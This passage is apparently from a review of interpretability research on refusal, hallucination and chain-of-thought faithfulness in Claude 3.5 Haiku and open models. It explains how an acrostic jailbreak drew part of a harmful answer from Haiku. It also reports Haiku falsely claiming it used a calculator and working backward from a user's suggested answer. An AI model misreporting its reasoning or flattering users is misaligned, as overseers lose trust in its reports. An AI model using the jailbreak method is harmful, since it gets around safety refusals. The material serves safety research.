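The researchers then looked at a hallucination that Haiku produced without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he was not one of its authors. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the Haiku study, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

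On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. Boosting the "known answer" features made Haiku invent a paper, and stronger boosts had a larger effect. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined.

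Haiku probably recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model did not know the answer. It then produced the most plausible title it could. This convincingly explains one error, but it doesn't establish how many of Haiku's hallucinations arise this way. A stronger test would compare many questions about the same person, including some that Haiku answers correctly and some that it gets wrong, to show whether the "known answer" features respond to the particular fact or mainly to the name.

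### What Ferrando and colleagues had already found

Much of this was known four months before the Haiku study. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities in Gemma 2 models, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. The entities were basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

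For each feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they calculated a separation score from the fraction of entities on which the feature was active:

$$s_{j}^{t} = f_{j}^{\text{known},t} - f_{j}^{\text{unknown},t}$$

For known entities, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for athletes. They found the best feature for unknown entities by reversing the subtraction. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

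Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could even make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, which the "unknown name" features did not do in Haiku. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

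The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat finetuning, so finetuning probably repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity attend less to unfamiliar names. Boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for familiar names.

The recognition features and their effect on refusals were known before the Haiku study. Lindsey and colleagues added the idea that the model declines by default and that signs of familiarity suppress this, and they used it to explain a naturally occurring hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues had broader evidence because they tested many more prompts and used random features as controls.

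### Do the features work at normal strength?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the same two Gemma features matter at their normal values.

Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature reproduced the published effect, raising Gemma's refusal rate on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. Changing the feature only at the last token of the entity's name had a smaller effect. Setting it to about the 95th percentile of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. Setting it to the far higher value that the published steering reaches raised them by 12 points.

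In a second test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma declined 27.7 percentage points more of the unknown group. To see how much of this gap a feature could produce, they copied its value from the unknown question into the known one:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

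Here $c_0$ is the question about the known entity, $Z_0$ is the feature's value on it, and $Z_1$ is its value on the matched unknown question. $Y$ records whether the model declines, and $\Delta_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural gap of 27.7 points. A result of 1 would mean copying the feature reproduces the whole gap. Copying in the opposite direction measures how much of the gap disappears without the feature's usual value.

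Che and Li also tested a direction calculated from the difference between the model's average activity on known entities and on unknown ones. This direction is not limited to one feature.

| What Che and Li copied | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Averaged direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
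| Averaged direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The unknown-entity feature reproduced 12% of the gap, or about 3 percentage points. The averaged directions had larger effects, so familiarity seems to influence refusals, but through activity that a single feature captures poorly.

Another experiment used pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the model's whole state at the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered almost all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

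These results don't refute the account of Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model and intervened on groups of features from a cross-layer transcoder. But their interventions were also far stronger than natural activity, so the same objection applies. Copying the values of the "known answer" features from the Karpathy prompt into the Batson prompt would be a fairer test than boosting those features until the model answers.

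### Looking for the circuit in open models

The joint review of open replications by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes several circuits in small models, but not the default "can't answer" circuit. The closest attempt to repeat the experiment is an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, which used the circuit-tracer library on the Jordan and Batkin prompts.

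In the post, 4,697 features were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Boosting them to twice their normal strength on the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the output stopped making sense. These features must have included some for Jordan's sport as well as some for familiarity, so this result is less informative than the random sports in Haiku.

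Removing all 4,697 features reduced the probability of "basketball" on the Jordan prompt by 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features reduced it by about 29. The author also removed a smaller set of 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented entities. This had less effect than removing random features. The post therefore found no small recognition circuit. It could not test the default refusal because it used the base version of Gemma, which has not been finetuned to decline questions.

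In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the recognition feature in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen known entity would score higher than a randomly chosen unknown one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simple probe did about as well. The recognition signal therefore extends beyond small models, but steering with the best feature did not help the model decline the right questions.

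#### Recognition without refusal

In the Karpathy case, the refusal mechanism responded to faulty recognition. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, in which the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had information about whether an entity was real, but this did not reliably lead to a refusal. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate invented entities, such as a country called Norlandia, from real ones. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

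Galeone and colleagues compared the direction that detects an invented entity with the direction that produces a refusal, which they built from the output weights of words such as "cannot". The two were about 83 degrees apart, nearly at right angles. Adding a detection direction taken from the model's own activity even reduced refusals. The angle was almost the same before and after instruction tuning. However, Galeone and colleagues warn that an angle alone does not predict whether steering will work.

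#### Answering first, correcting later

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer, or whose accompanying text lacks the information needed. They measured each model's preference just before its first output token:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

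The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know", $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens, and $z_t$ is a token's logit. A positive value means the model is about to answer. The value was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. The components whose gates resisted that pressure made up about 5% of those in a typical model. Those that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote declining mostly came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

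This differs from the account of Haiku, in which the model declines by default. The two accounts could both be true. "Default" means that a feature is active unless something suppresses it, which implies little about its layer. Analyzing whole attention heads and MLP layers is also too coarse to reveal one feature inhibiting another. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of a strong default refusal. When they amplified the components that favor declining, even by a factor of 1,000, the models still answered a substantial share of the unanswerable questions.

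### Attempts to reduce hallucination

Boosting "can't answer" features would make the model attempt fewer unanswerable questions, but it would also make it decline questions it could answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested up to threefold amplification of the components that favor declining. The share of unanswerable questions the model tried to answer fell from about 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions it declined rose from 32% to 42%.

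Reading the components' activity worked better than changing it. A small network trained on that activity to decide whether the model should answer was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the model's own preference. It also cut wrongly declined questions to 13%, and it worked on two question sets that were not in its training data.

Galeone and colleagues improved Gemma's refusals by steering it along a direction rotated 15 degrees from the detection direction towards the refusal direction. Gemma then declined 73% and 60% of the questions in two new groups of invented entities, but under 2% of questions about real ones. In the harder group, which used plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", the rate before steering was 13%. The test had only 115 questions, so these figures are rough.

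Vicentino's experiment shows why refusals and statistical significance alone are not enough to judge such methods. Removing 200 recognition-related features had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model less accurate. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues trained the benefits of steering into a model's weights, so nobody has to monitor and adjust the model's activity while it runs. They report that the method also works on unfamiliar subject areas and on models that handle images. The method builds on the finding that models represent their own knowledge, as Ferrando and colleagues' work does, but not on attribution graphs or Haiku's default circuit.

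Using familiarity to decide whether to answer can reduce errors, but *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) notes that such a system would decline more often on little-known people and places, including when the model has the right answer. The paper also found that steering could suppress refusals as easily as induce them, so someone with access to a model's internals could remove the safeguard.

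### Familiar names and false answers

Recognizing a name does not reliably show that a model has the right fact. In the Forum post, Gemma's top prediction for the Eiffel Tower's location was Dubai when the prompt was in Arabic, even though the tower is a familiar landmark.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied this kind of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). A model may correctly write that Barack Obama studied in Chicago, then use the same association to write wrongly that he was born there. To identify such errors, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as an associated hallucination. They classed the rest as unassociated, meaning that the answer depended little on the subject.

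Associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall inside the models. In Llama, detection methods based on internal activity scored AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Some of the similarity results from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, but separate interventions on the subject's representation also showed it.

Models trained to decline learned to do so for 82% of unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of associated ones. A mechanism that declines unfamiliar names could catch many unassociated hallucinations, but it would miss most errors about famous subjects. Associated hallucinations made up about 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall and roughly 29% of its wrong answers about the most popular subjects.

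The Karpathy error seems to be one of these, since the model linked a famous deep learning researcher to a famous deep learning paper. Haiku's "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so there may have been some internal sign that the answer was unreliable. It is unknown whether that difference holds across many questions.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one stored. *HACK* (2025) separates these errors from those caused by missing knowledge, and reports that steering towards correct answers helped only when the model already had the knowledge. Steering cannot supply a missing fact, so the useful response in that case is to decline, and the circuit in Haiku appears to produce that response.

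A model's familiarity with a subject matters even less when it is supposed to answer from documents it has been given, because adding anything the documents do not support is an error. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that is consistently active before the model invents numbers and times. Suppressing this feature did not stop the model from inventing numbers.

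## How does a model refuse a harmful request, and why did one jailbreak partly work?

To refuse a request that could help someone cause harm, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to lead to a refusal. A jailbreak could interfere with either step. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study an ordinary refusal and a jailbreak that got Haiku to give part of a harmful answer before stopping.

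### A refusal that depends on chemistry

To study an ordinary refusal, the researchers asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product on its own, but it refuses to advertise them together because mixing them releases a toxic gas. The model has to consider both products together to recognize the danger.

Haiku's refusals very often start with "I", as in "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word. Features for "bleach", "ammonia" and cleaning activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. Those activate general features that respond to many kinds of harmful user requests. These in turn activate features for an assistant's refusal, which activate features that promote "I". Lindsey and colleagues say the boundaries between these last groups are fuzzy.

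The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user, but the features for the assistant character and for refusal inhibit them. The researchers suspect that finetuning pushed Haiku so strongly towards a standard apology that it apologizes instead of warning the user, even where a warning would be appropriate.

To test the path, they suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, at minus two or three times normal strength, and had it write its most likely response. The results, as Lindsey and colleagues describe them, were:

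| Features suppressed | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | An immediate warning instead of the standard refusal |

Haiku added a late warning to the advertisement because the danger features could become active again on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own answer, where the researchers had not suppressed anything.

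In the most informative test, suppressing the "harmful request" features stopped Haiku from refusing, but it still wrote about the danger. This suggests that the model represents the danger and the decision to refuse separately. If the suppression had only damaged its handling of the topic, we would expect the danger to disappear from the response too. However, each of these tests relies on one response to one prompt.

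### Connections across many prompts

Lindsey and colleagues examined the weights of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to find out whether Haiku handles other dangers in the same way. Each feature reads and writes in fixed directions, so its basic connections to other features are the same for every prompt. The researchers adjusted these connections for how active the features tend to be together, because two features can be strongly connected but never active in the same text. They call the adjusted connections global weights.

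Tracing the global weights back from a "harmful request" feature led to features for assassination, criminals and blackmail, which respond to these subjects in any kind of text, not only in conversations with an assistant. Tracing the weights forward led to refusal features in later layers.

The researchers then made attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were also strongly connected to each other in the global weights. This is much better evidence of a general mechanism than the cleaning advertisement alone. The graphs and the global weights are not fully independent evidence, though, because both come from the same CLT and will be misleading if it divides up the model's activity in a misleading way.

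### One direction or many features?

An earlier account of refusal was much simpler. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a model's average activity on harmful instructions and subtracted its average activity on harmless ones. This gave a single vector $\mathbf{r}$ for each model. They then removed that direction from the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$ at every layer and token position:

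$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{T}\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to a length of one. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now often complied. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the activity made the models refuse harmless instructions.

This finding could be consistent with the several dozen features in Haiku, despite the apparent conflict. If many features write partly in the same direction, removing that direction weakens all of them at once. Removing a single direction can reliably turn off refusals without explaining how the model decides to refuse.

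Later work on open models also found more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ such that every combination of the form

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, \mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations forms a cone. The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it, and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Finding one direction that works therefore doesn't show that it is the only one. Lindsey and colleagues cite the cones as consistent with their own result, since the output directions of Haiku's influential refusal features fall loosely into several groups by meaning.

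Some of this variety reflects what the model is refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. It also uses sparse autoencoders to find the features involved, with a version of Ferrando and colleagues' separation score that compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. A core set of features is shared across categories, and other features are specific to one category. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into components that align with different categories, but it tests the vocabulary of refusals more than the decision to refuse.

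Features may also interact, and studying them one by one would miss this. *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. It started with features close to a refusal direction, dropped the unnecessary ones, and then modelled how the rest interacted.

### Did finetuning connect harm to refusal?

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many separate dangers in pretraining, and that finetuning then connected them to general "harmful request" features that trigger a refusal. Features for particular dangers are mostly active on ordinary text like the pretraining data, while the "harmful request" features are mostly active in conversations with an assistant. CLTs trained only on pretraining data also contained very few refusal features.

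The last point is weaker than it looks, because a CLT can only learn features for things that occur in its own training text, and ordinary web pages contain few examples of assistants refusing requests. The missing features may reflect that text more than the effects of finetuning on the model.

Open models offer a better test because researchers can compare them before and after finetuning. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) made this comparison for 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and finetuning did not consistently make the probes more accurate. Finetuning instead made the MLP layers write a refusal signal in response to harmful requests. Altering the output of earlier attention layers shifted this signal, but restoring the original outputs of later MLP layers undid much of the shift.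 The MLP layers therefore seem to turn information about harm into a refusal.

This supports the broad idea that models learn about harm in pretraining and mostly learn to refuse in finetuning, but it doesn't show that finetuning combines separate dangers into one general feature. It also suggests that attribution graphs could miss much of how a model detects harm, because they hold attention patterns fixed.

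*SafeEvo* (2026) found that pretrained models refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries before any safety training. It also extracted circuits from Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, each containing less than 1% of the model's parameters. Disabling a circuit reduced refusals to below 1%, and the paper compared this with disabling a random set of components of the same size. Each circuit on its own refused 100% of a new set of harmful queries. A circuit that refused everything would get the same score, so this result alone does not show that the circuits can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

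Other studies found the same order of steps as in the cleaning advertisement. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes three harmless requests worded to come close to what the chat version of Gemma 2 2B would refuse. The model answered one about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, but the researchers found an "infectious disease" feature that could trigger a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separated features specific to one type of harm from those common to many. The common features had a stronger causal effect on refusal, and suppressing them blocked the effect of the specific ones.

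Attention heads may divide the work in a similar way. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) distinguishes heads that attend to a harmful word in the request from heads that write a refusal signal while the model is responding. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed by one word to find the first kind.

### How the jailbreak got started

Haiku refuses when a user directly asks how to make a bomb. In the graph for that refusal, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which lead to the "harmful request" and refusal features. In the jailbreak, the user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked Haiku to put the letters together. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions and then refused to continue.

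The graph suggests that Haiku wrote the hidden word without first representing it. Several groups of features each picked out an initial letter and promoted outputs with that letter in the right place. Their effects added up in the logits, making the complete word the most likely output, but no feature in the graph represented the whole word. At this point, the model had nothing that could have activated its features for bombs or weapons.

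Haiku's mistakes fit this explanation. It almost always got the first three letters right but got the end of the word wrong roughly 10% of the time. Oddly, the features for the final letter did not help promote the correct word. The CLT may also have missed a feature for the whole word, so the absence of one from the graph does not prove that Haiku lacks it.

### Why Haiku did not refuse once it had written the word

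After Haiku wrote the word, features for bombs and explosives became active, but the model did not refuse. Its next few words came mainly from features for giving instructions, copying earlier text and following grammar. Lindsey and colleagues found that two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on the word itself, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels in the direct request.

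As with the question about Michael Jordan, the graph could not directly show why Haiku did not refuse, so the researchers compared it with the graph for the direct request. They hypothesized that Haiku had information that the topic was a bomb and that the user wanted instructions, but that attention had not combined the two. The "making a bomb" features became active only after Haiku had restated the request in its answer.

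To test this, the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word Haiku had just written, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. This raised the "harmful request" features to 70% of their level in the direct request, and raised the probability that Haiku would start a refusal with "I" to 85%.

A push this strong on almost any feature related to danger might produce a refusal, so the researchers also tried features for the word "bomb" in general. Even at 50 times normal strength, a general "bomb" feature raised the probability of a refusal to only 6%. This is convincing evidence that Haiku needed a representation of making a bomb to refuse at this point, not just a stronger representation of bombs in general.

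### How grammar kept the answer going

Once Haiku had restated the request, the "making a bomb" features rose to about 80% of their level when the request was made directly. The model now represented the request as harmful, but it was in the middle of a sentence offering instructions and had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. One word later, it still avoided giving real instructions in about 30% of its possible responses, for instance by mentioning ingredients vaguely and saying it would not name them.

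After the first specific ingredient, the chance of a refusal almost disappeared. A refusal in the middle of the list would have been ungrammatical, and Haiku was more than 99% likely to continue the list until the sentence or clause ended, based on the plausible next tokens at each position.

Haiku finished its sentence, then began its refusal with "However". In the graph, the "harmful request" features and features for the start of a new sentence together promoted this word. Another group of refusal features inhibited "However" and promoted "I", which would have started a more direct refusal. To see how much the "new sentence" features mattered, the researchers set them to zero, once with Haiku's attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change.

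| "New sentence" features | Attention patterns | Most likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | "However", followed by a refusal (59%) |
| Set to zero | Frozen | "I", starting a direct refusal (81%) |
| Set to zero | Free to change | More instructions (98%) |

The "new sentence" features influence Haiku's refusal mostly by changing its attention patterns, an effect the attribution graph does not show because it holds attention fixed. In the graph, the features seem to affect only how Haiku words its refusal, but removing them prevented the refusal when attention could respond, as it can in the real model. The test that restored the refusal earlier in the response also worked only when the researchers let the attention patterns change.

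If Haiku needs a new sentence to start refusing, discouraging it from ending sentences should make the jailbreak more effective. Lindsey and colleagues tried this and found that it did, somewhat. But when they replaced one word in the prompt with another that had the same initial, Haiku became highly likely to refuse just after restating the request. Their account of the letters and the grammar doesn't explain why changing that word mattered.

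A similar conflict occurs in open models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) analyzes jailbreaks that exploit a model's tendency to continue text. The researchers scaled the activity of safety-related attention heads while the model judged whether a request was harmful. They designed the task so that the model's tendency to refuse would not affect its judgement, which let them separate heads that represent harmfulness from those that help carry out a refusal.

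### A refusal that grammar kept going

Chen and Lindsey (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that grammar can also prolong a refusal, based on a jailbreak that failed. The prompt gave the letters of the same word openly instead of hiding them in other words. They expected it to be a useful midpoint between the direct request and the successful jailbreak. Haiku refused, but the graph contained no features for making a bomb. Features for "bomb" led directly to the "harmful request" features, and tracing further back led mostly to error nodes, so the original cause of the refusal is unknown.

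The graph was still useful because it showed that the refusal hardly depended on the verb "make". Chen and Lindsey therefore predicted that Haiku would also refuse a harmless version of the prompt that asked how to *detect* a bomb. It did, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. Further tests showed that spelling out the word made Haiku refuse more often. This is strong evidence for that part of the graph because the researchers used it to predict unexpected behavior and confirmed the prediction without changing any of the model's features.

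To explain the false accusation, the researchers made a graph for the word "creating" in Haiku's reply. Haiku had already written the start of a refusal, and the next words had to say what it was refusing. Features for refusing and features for bombs together promoted words for something Haiku would normally refuse to explain. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which correctly described the request.

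### What the missing attention can do

By November 2025 Anthropic researchers could trace some of the attention effects missing from the jailbreak graph. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied another way Haiku withholds help. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce.

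Haiku still had the information it needed, since in about 93% of cases a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The problem was in the attention heads that normally select the answer. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing its key with a query from the current position, and it attends more to positions with higher scores. Features in the query and the key can raise or lower the score. Here, a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query interacted with harm features in the keys to reduce attention to the correct answer.

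Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, perhaps because Haiku represents harm with many features across many layers. Boosting the harm feature on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement, so this behavior appeared only after finetuning.

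Goel and colleagues show that harm and refusal features in the same model can change an answer through attention, and that an attribution graph with frozen attention could miss the main cause. They studied a different task from the jailbreak, so their result does not explain what is missing from the jailbreak's graph.

### Do other jailbreaks work the same way?

The jailbreak got past Haiku at first because the model did not represent the harmful request. Some other jailbreaks seem to suppress refusal even though the model can still represent the request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, summarizes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found this.

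*HARC* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, most of all in Llama's later ones. The researchers suggest that certain jailbreaks exploit this by suppressing the refusal direction whether or not the model represents the harm. Haiku may have been in a similar state later in its response, when its "making a bomb" features were active but it continued the sentence.

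*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a very different jailbreak, in which Llama 3.1 8B gives dangerous medical advice. Its automated method builds attribution graphs from individual MLP neurons and groups the neurons into clusters. Without any intervention, the prompt produced harmful advice in 28% of 50 responses. Silencing a cluster of 13 neurons that responds to a mention of medication raised this to 88%, so those neurons normally help keep the model's advice safe. Doubling the activity of another cluster, which responds to a non-medical word in the prompt, raised the rate from 28% to 90%.

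Some results did not fit the clusters' labels. Silencing neurons that the system had labelled as deflecting unsafe medication questions eliminated harmful advice, although we would expect more of it. Arora and colleagues still show that particular groups of neurons can make this jailbreak succeed or fail. But the first stage of the Haiku jailbreak has no counterpart here, because nothing in the prompt was hidden and the model did not have to assemble a word.

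In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for what the graphs of successful jailbreaks have in common. They tried 30 jailbreak prompts on Llama 2 7B and paired each with a harmless request. For each pair, they measured how much the graphs differed overall, how many features the attack suppressed, how many new ones appeared, and how much the strength of the main paths changed. Only the change in path strength had a clear correlation with success, of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72).

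This correlation is weak evidence, because only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Many of the harmless requests were also about unrelated topics, such as baking a cake, so the paths could have changed because the subject did. The transcoders had only 4,096 features per layer, the same as the number of values in the model's residual stream vector, so the features probably mixed many concepts together. Wagle and colleagues state in their abstract that targeted interventions made models more robust, but in their main experiment, removing the three most important features did not stop any of the four successful attacks.

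A graph may also leave most of a jailbreak unexplained. Zenity Labs, a security company, made one for a partly successful jailbreak of Qwen3 1.7B. The graph's replacement score was 0.28, meaning that only 28% of the influence between the prompt and the output ran through features without passing through an error node.

The best evidence on jailbreaks in general comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, which did not use attribution graphs. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, then trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were very accurate on the methods they were trained on but often did poorly on new ones. This suggests that different jailbreaks succeed for different reasons.

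The Haiku graphs therefore explain one failure in detail. They show that a model can write a harmful word without first representing it, and that it may be unable to refuse until it reaches a suitable place in the sentence. We can't estimate from one hand-picked jailbreak how common either problem is. Different jailbreaks also need different defenses. Making harm features more sensitive might have stopped Haiku earlier, but it would do little against a jailbreak that suppresses refusals in a model that already represents the harm.

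## Can the graphs expose false reasoning or a hidden goal?

Two of the Haiku case studies resemble a safety audit, which looks for problems in a model that its developer may not know about. In one, Haiku's written reasoning misrepresented how it had reached an answer. In the other, researchers had trained a variant of Haiku to pursue a goal without disclosing it. Lindsey and colleagues present both as signs that attribution graphs might eventually help with such audits.

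### One real calculation and two false ones

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared one faithful example with two unfaithful ones. The faithful example required the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that Haiku got its answer by computing the square root of 64.

The unfaithful examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. In one of them, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making something up without caring whether it is true. They can't rule out a calculation that the method missed. For instance, Haiku might have favored certain digits because the cosine of a random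 number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

In the other unfaithful example, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it worked backwards, with features for "4" and "divide by 5" leading to 0.8 for the cosine. Its written steps instead went from the cosine to the final answer. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so a reader might well have taken 0.8 for a rounded result.

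To test this path, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model, which weakened the groups that came later in the graph. Suppressing the "say 8" features, or those that turn 4 and 5 into 0.8, made Haiku less likely to continue with an 8. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved its answer away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always ended with the correct answer.

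Changing the suggestion is the more convincing test because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on how anyone labelled the features. For the same reason, an auditor who suspected the problem could have confirmed it without a graph, by asking the same question with several different suggestions. The graph additionally shows Haiku's method, which was to divide the suggested answer by 5 to get an intermediate value that fit.

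Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find, which auditors often won't have. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion at all. Features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have directed attention to the user's answer. The original graphs can't show this, but Kamath and colleagues' later extension of the method to attention could test it.

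### Detecting bad reasoning automatically

Lindsey and colleagues left open whether unfaithful reasoning produces a pattern in the graphs that a program could detect on new prompts. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in the graphs of incorrect reasoning. Incorrect reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning because a chain of thought can contain a mistake and still be faithful.

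Researchers made a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning and described each graph with numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to pick out the incorrect steps from these numbers. On arithmetic problems, it scored an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that did not use graphs. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.63. To catch 95% of the incorrect steps in GSM8K, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the correct ones.

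The classifier also transferred poorly. When trained only on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on the word problems, worse than the best method without graphs. Training it on several kinds of problem together fixed this, but an auditor may not know in advance which kinds of error to include. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for practical use.

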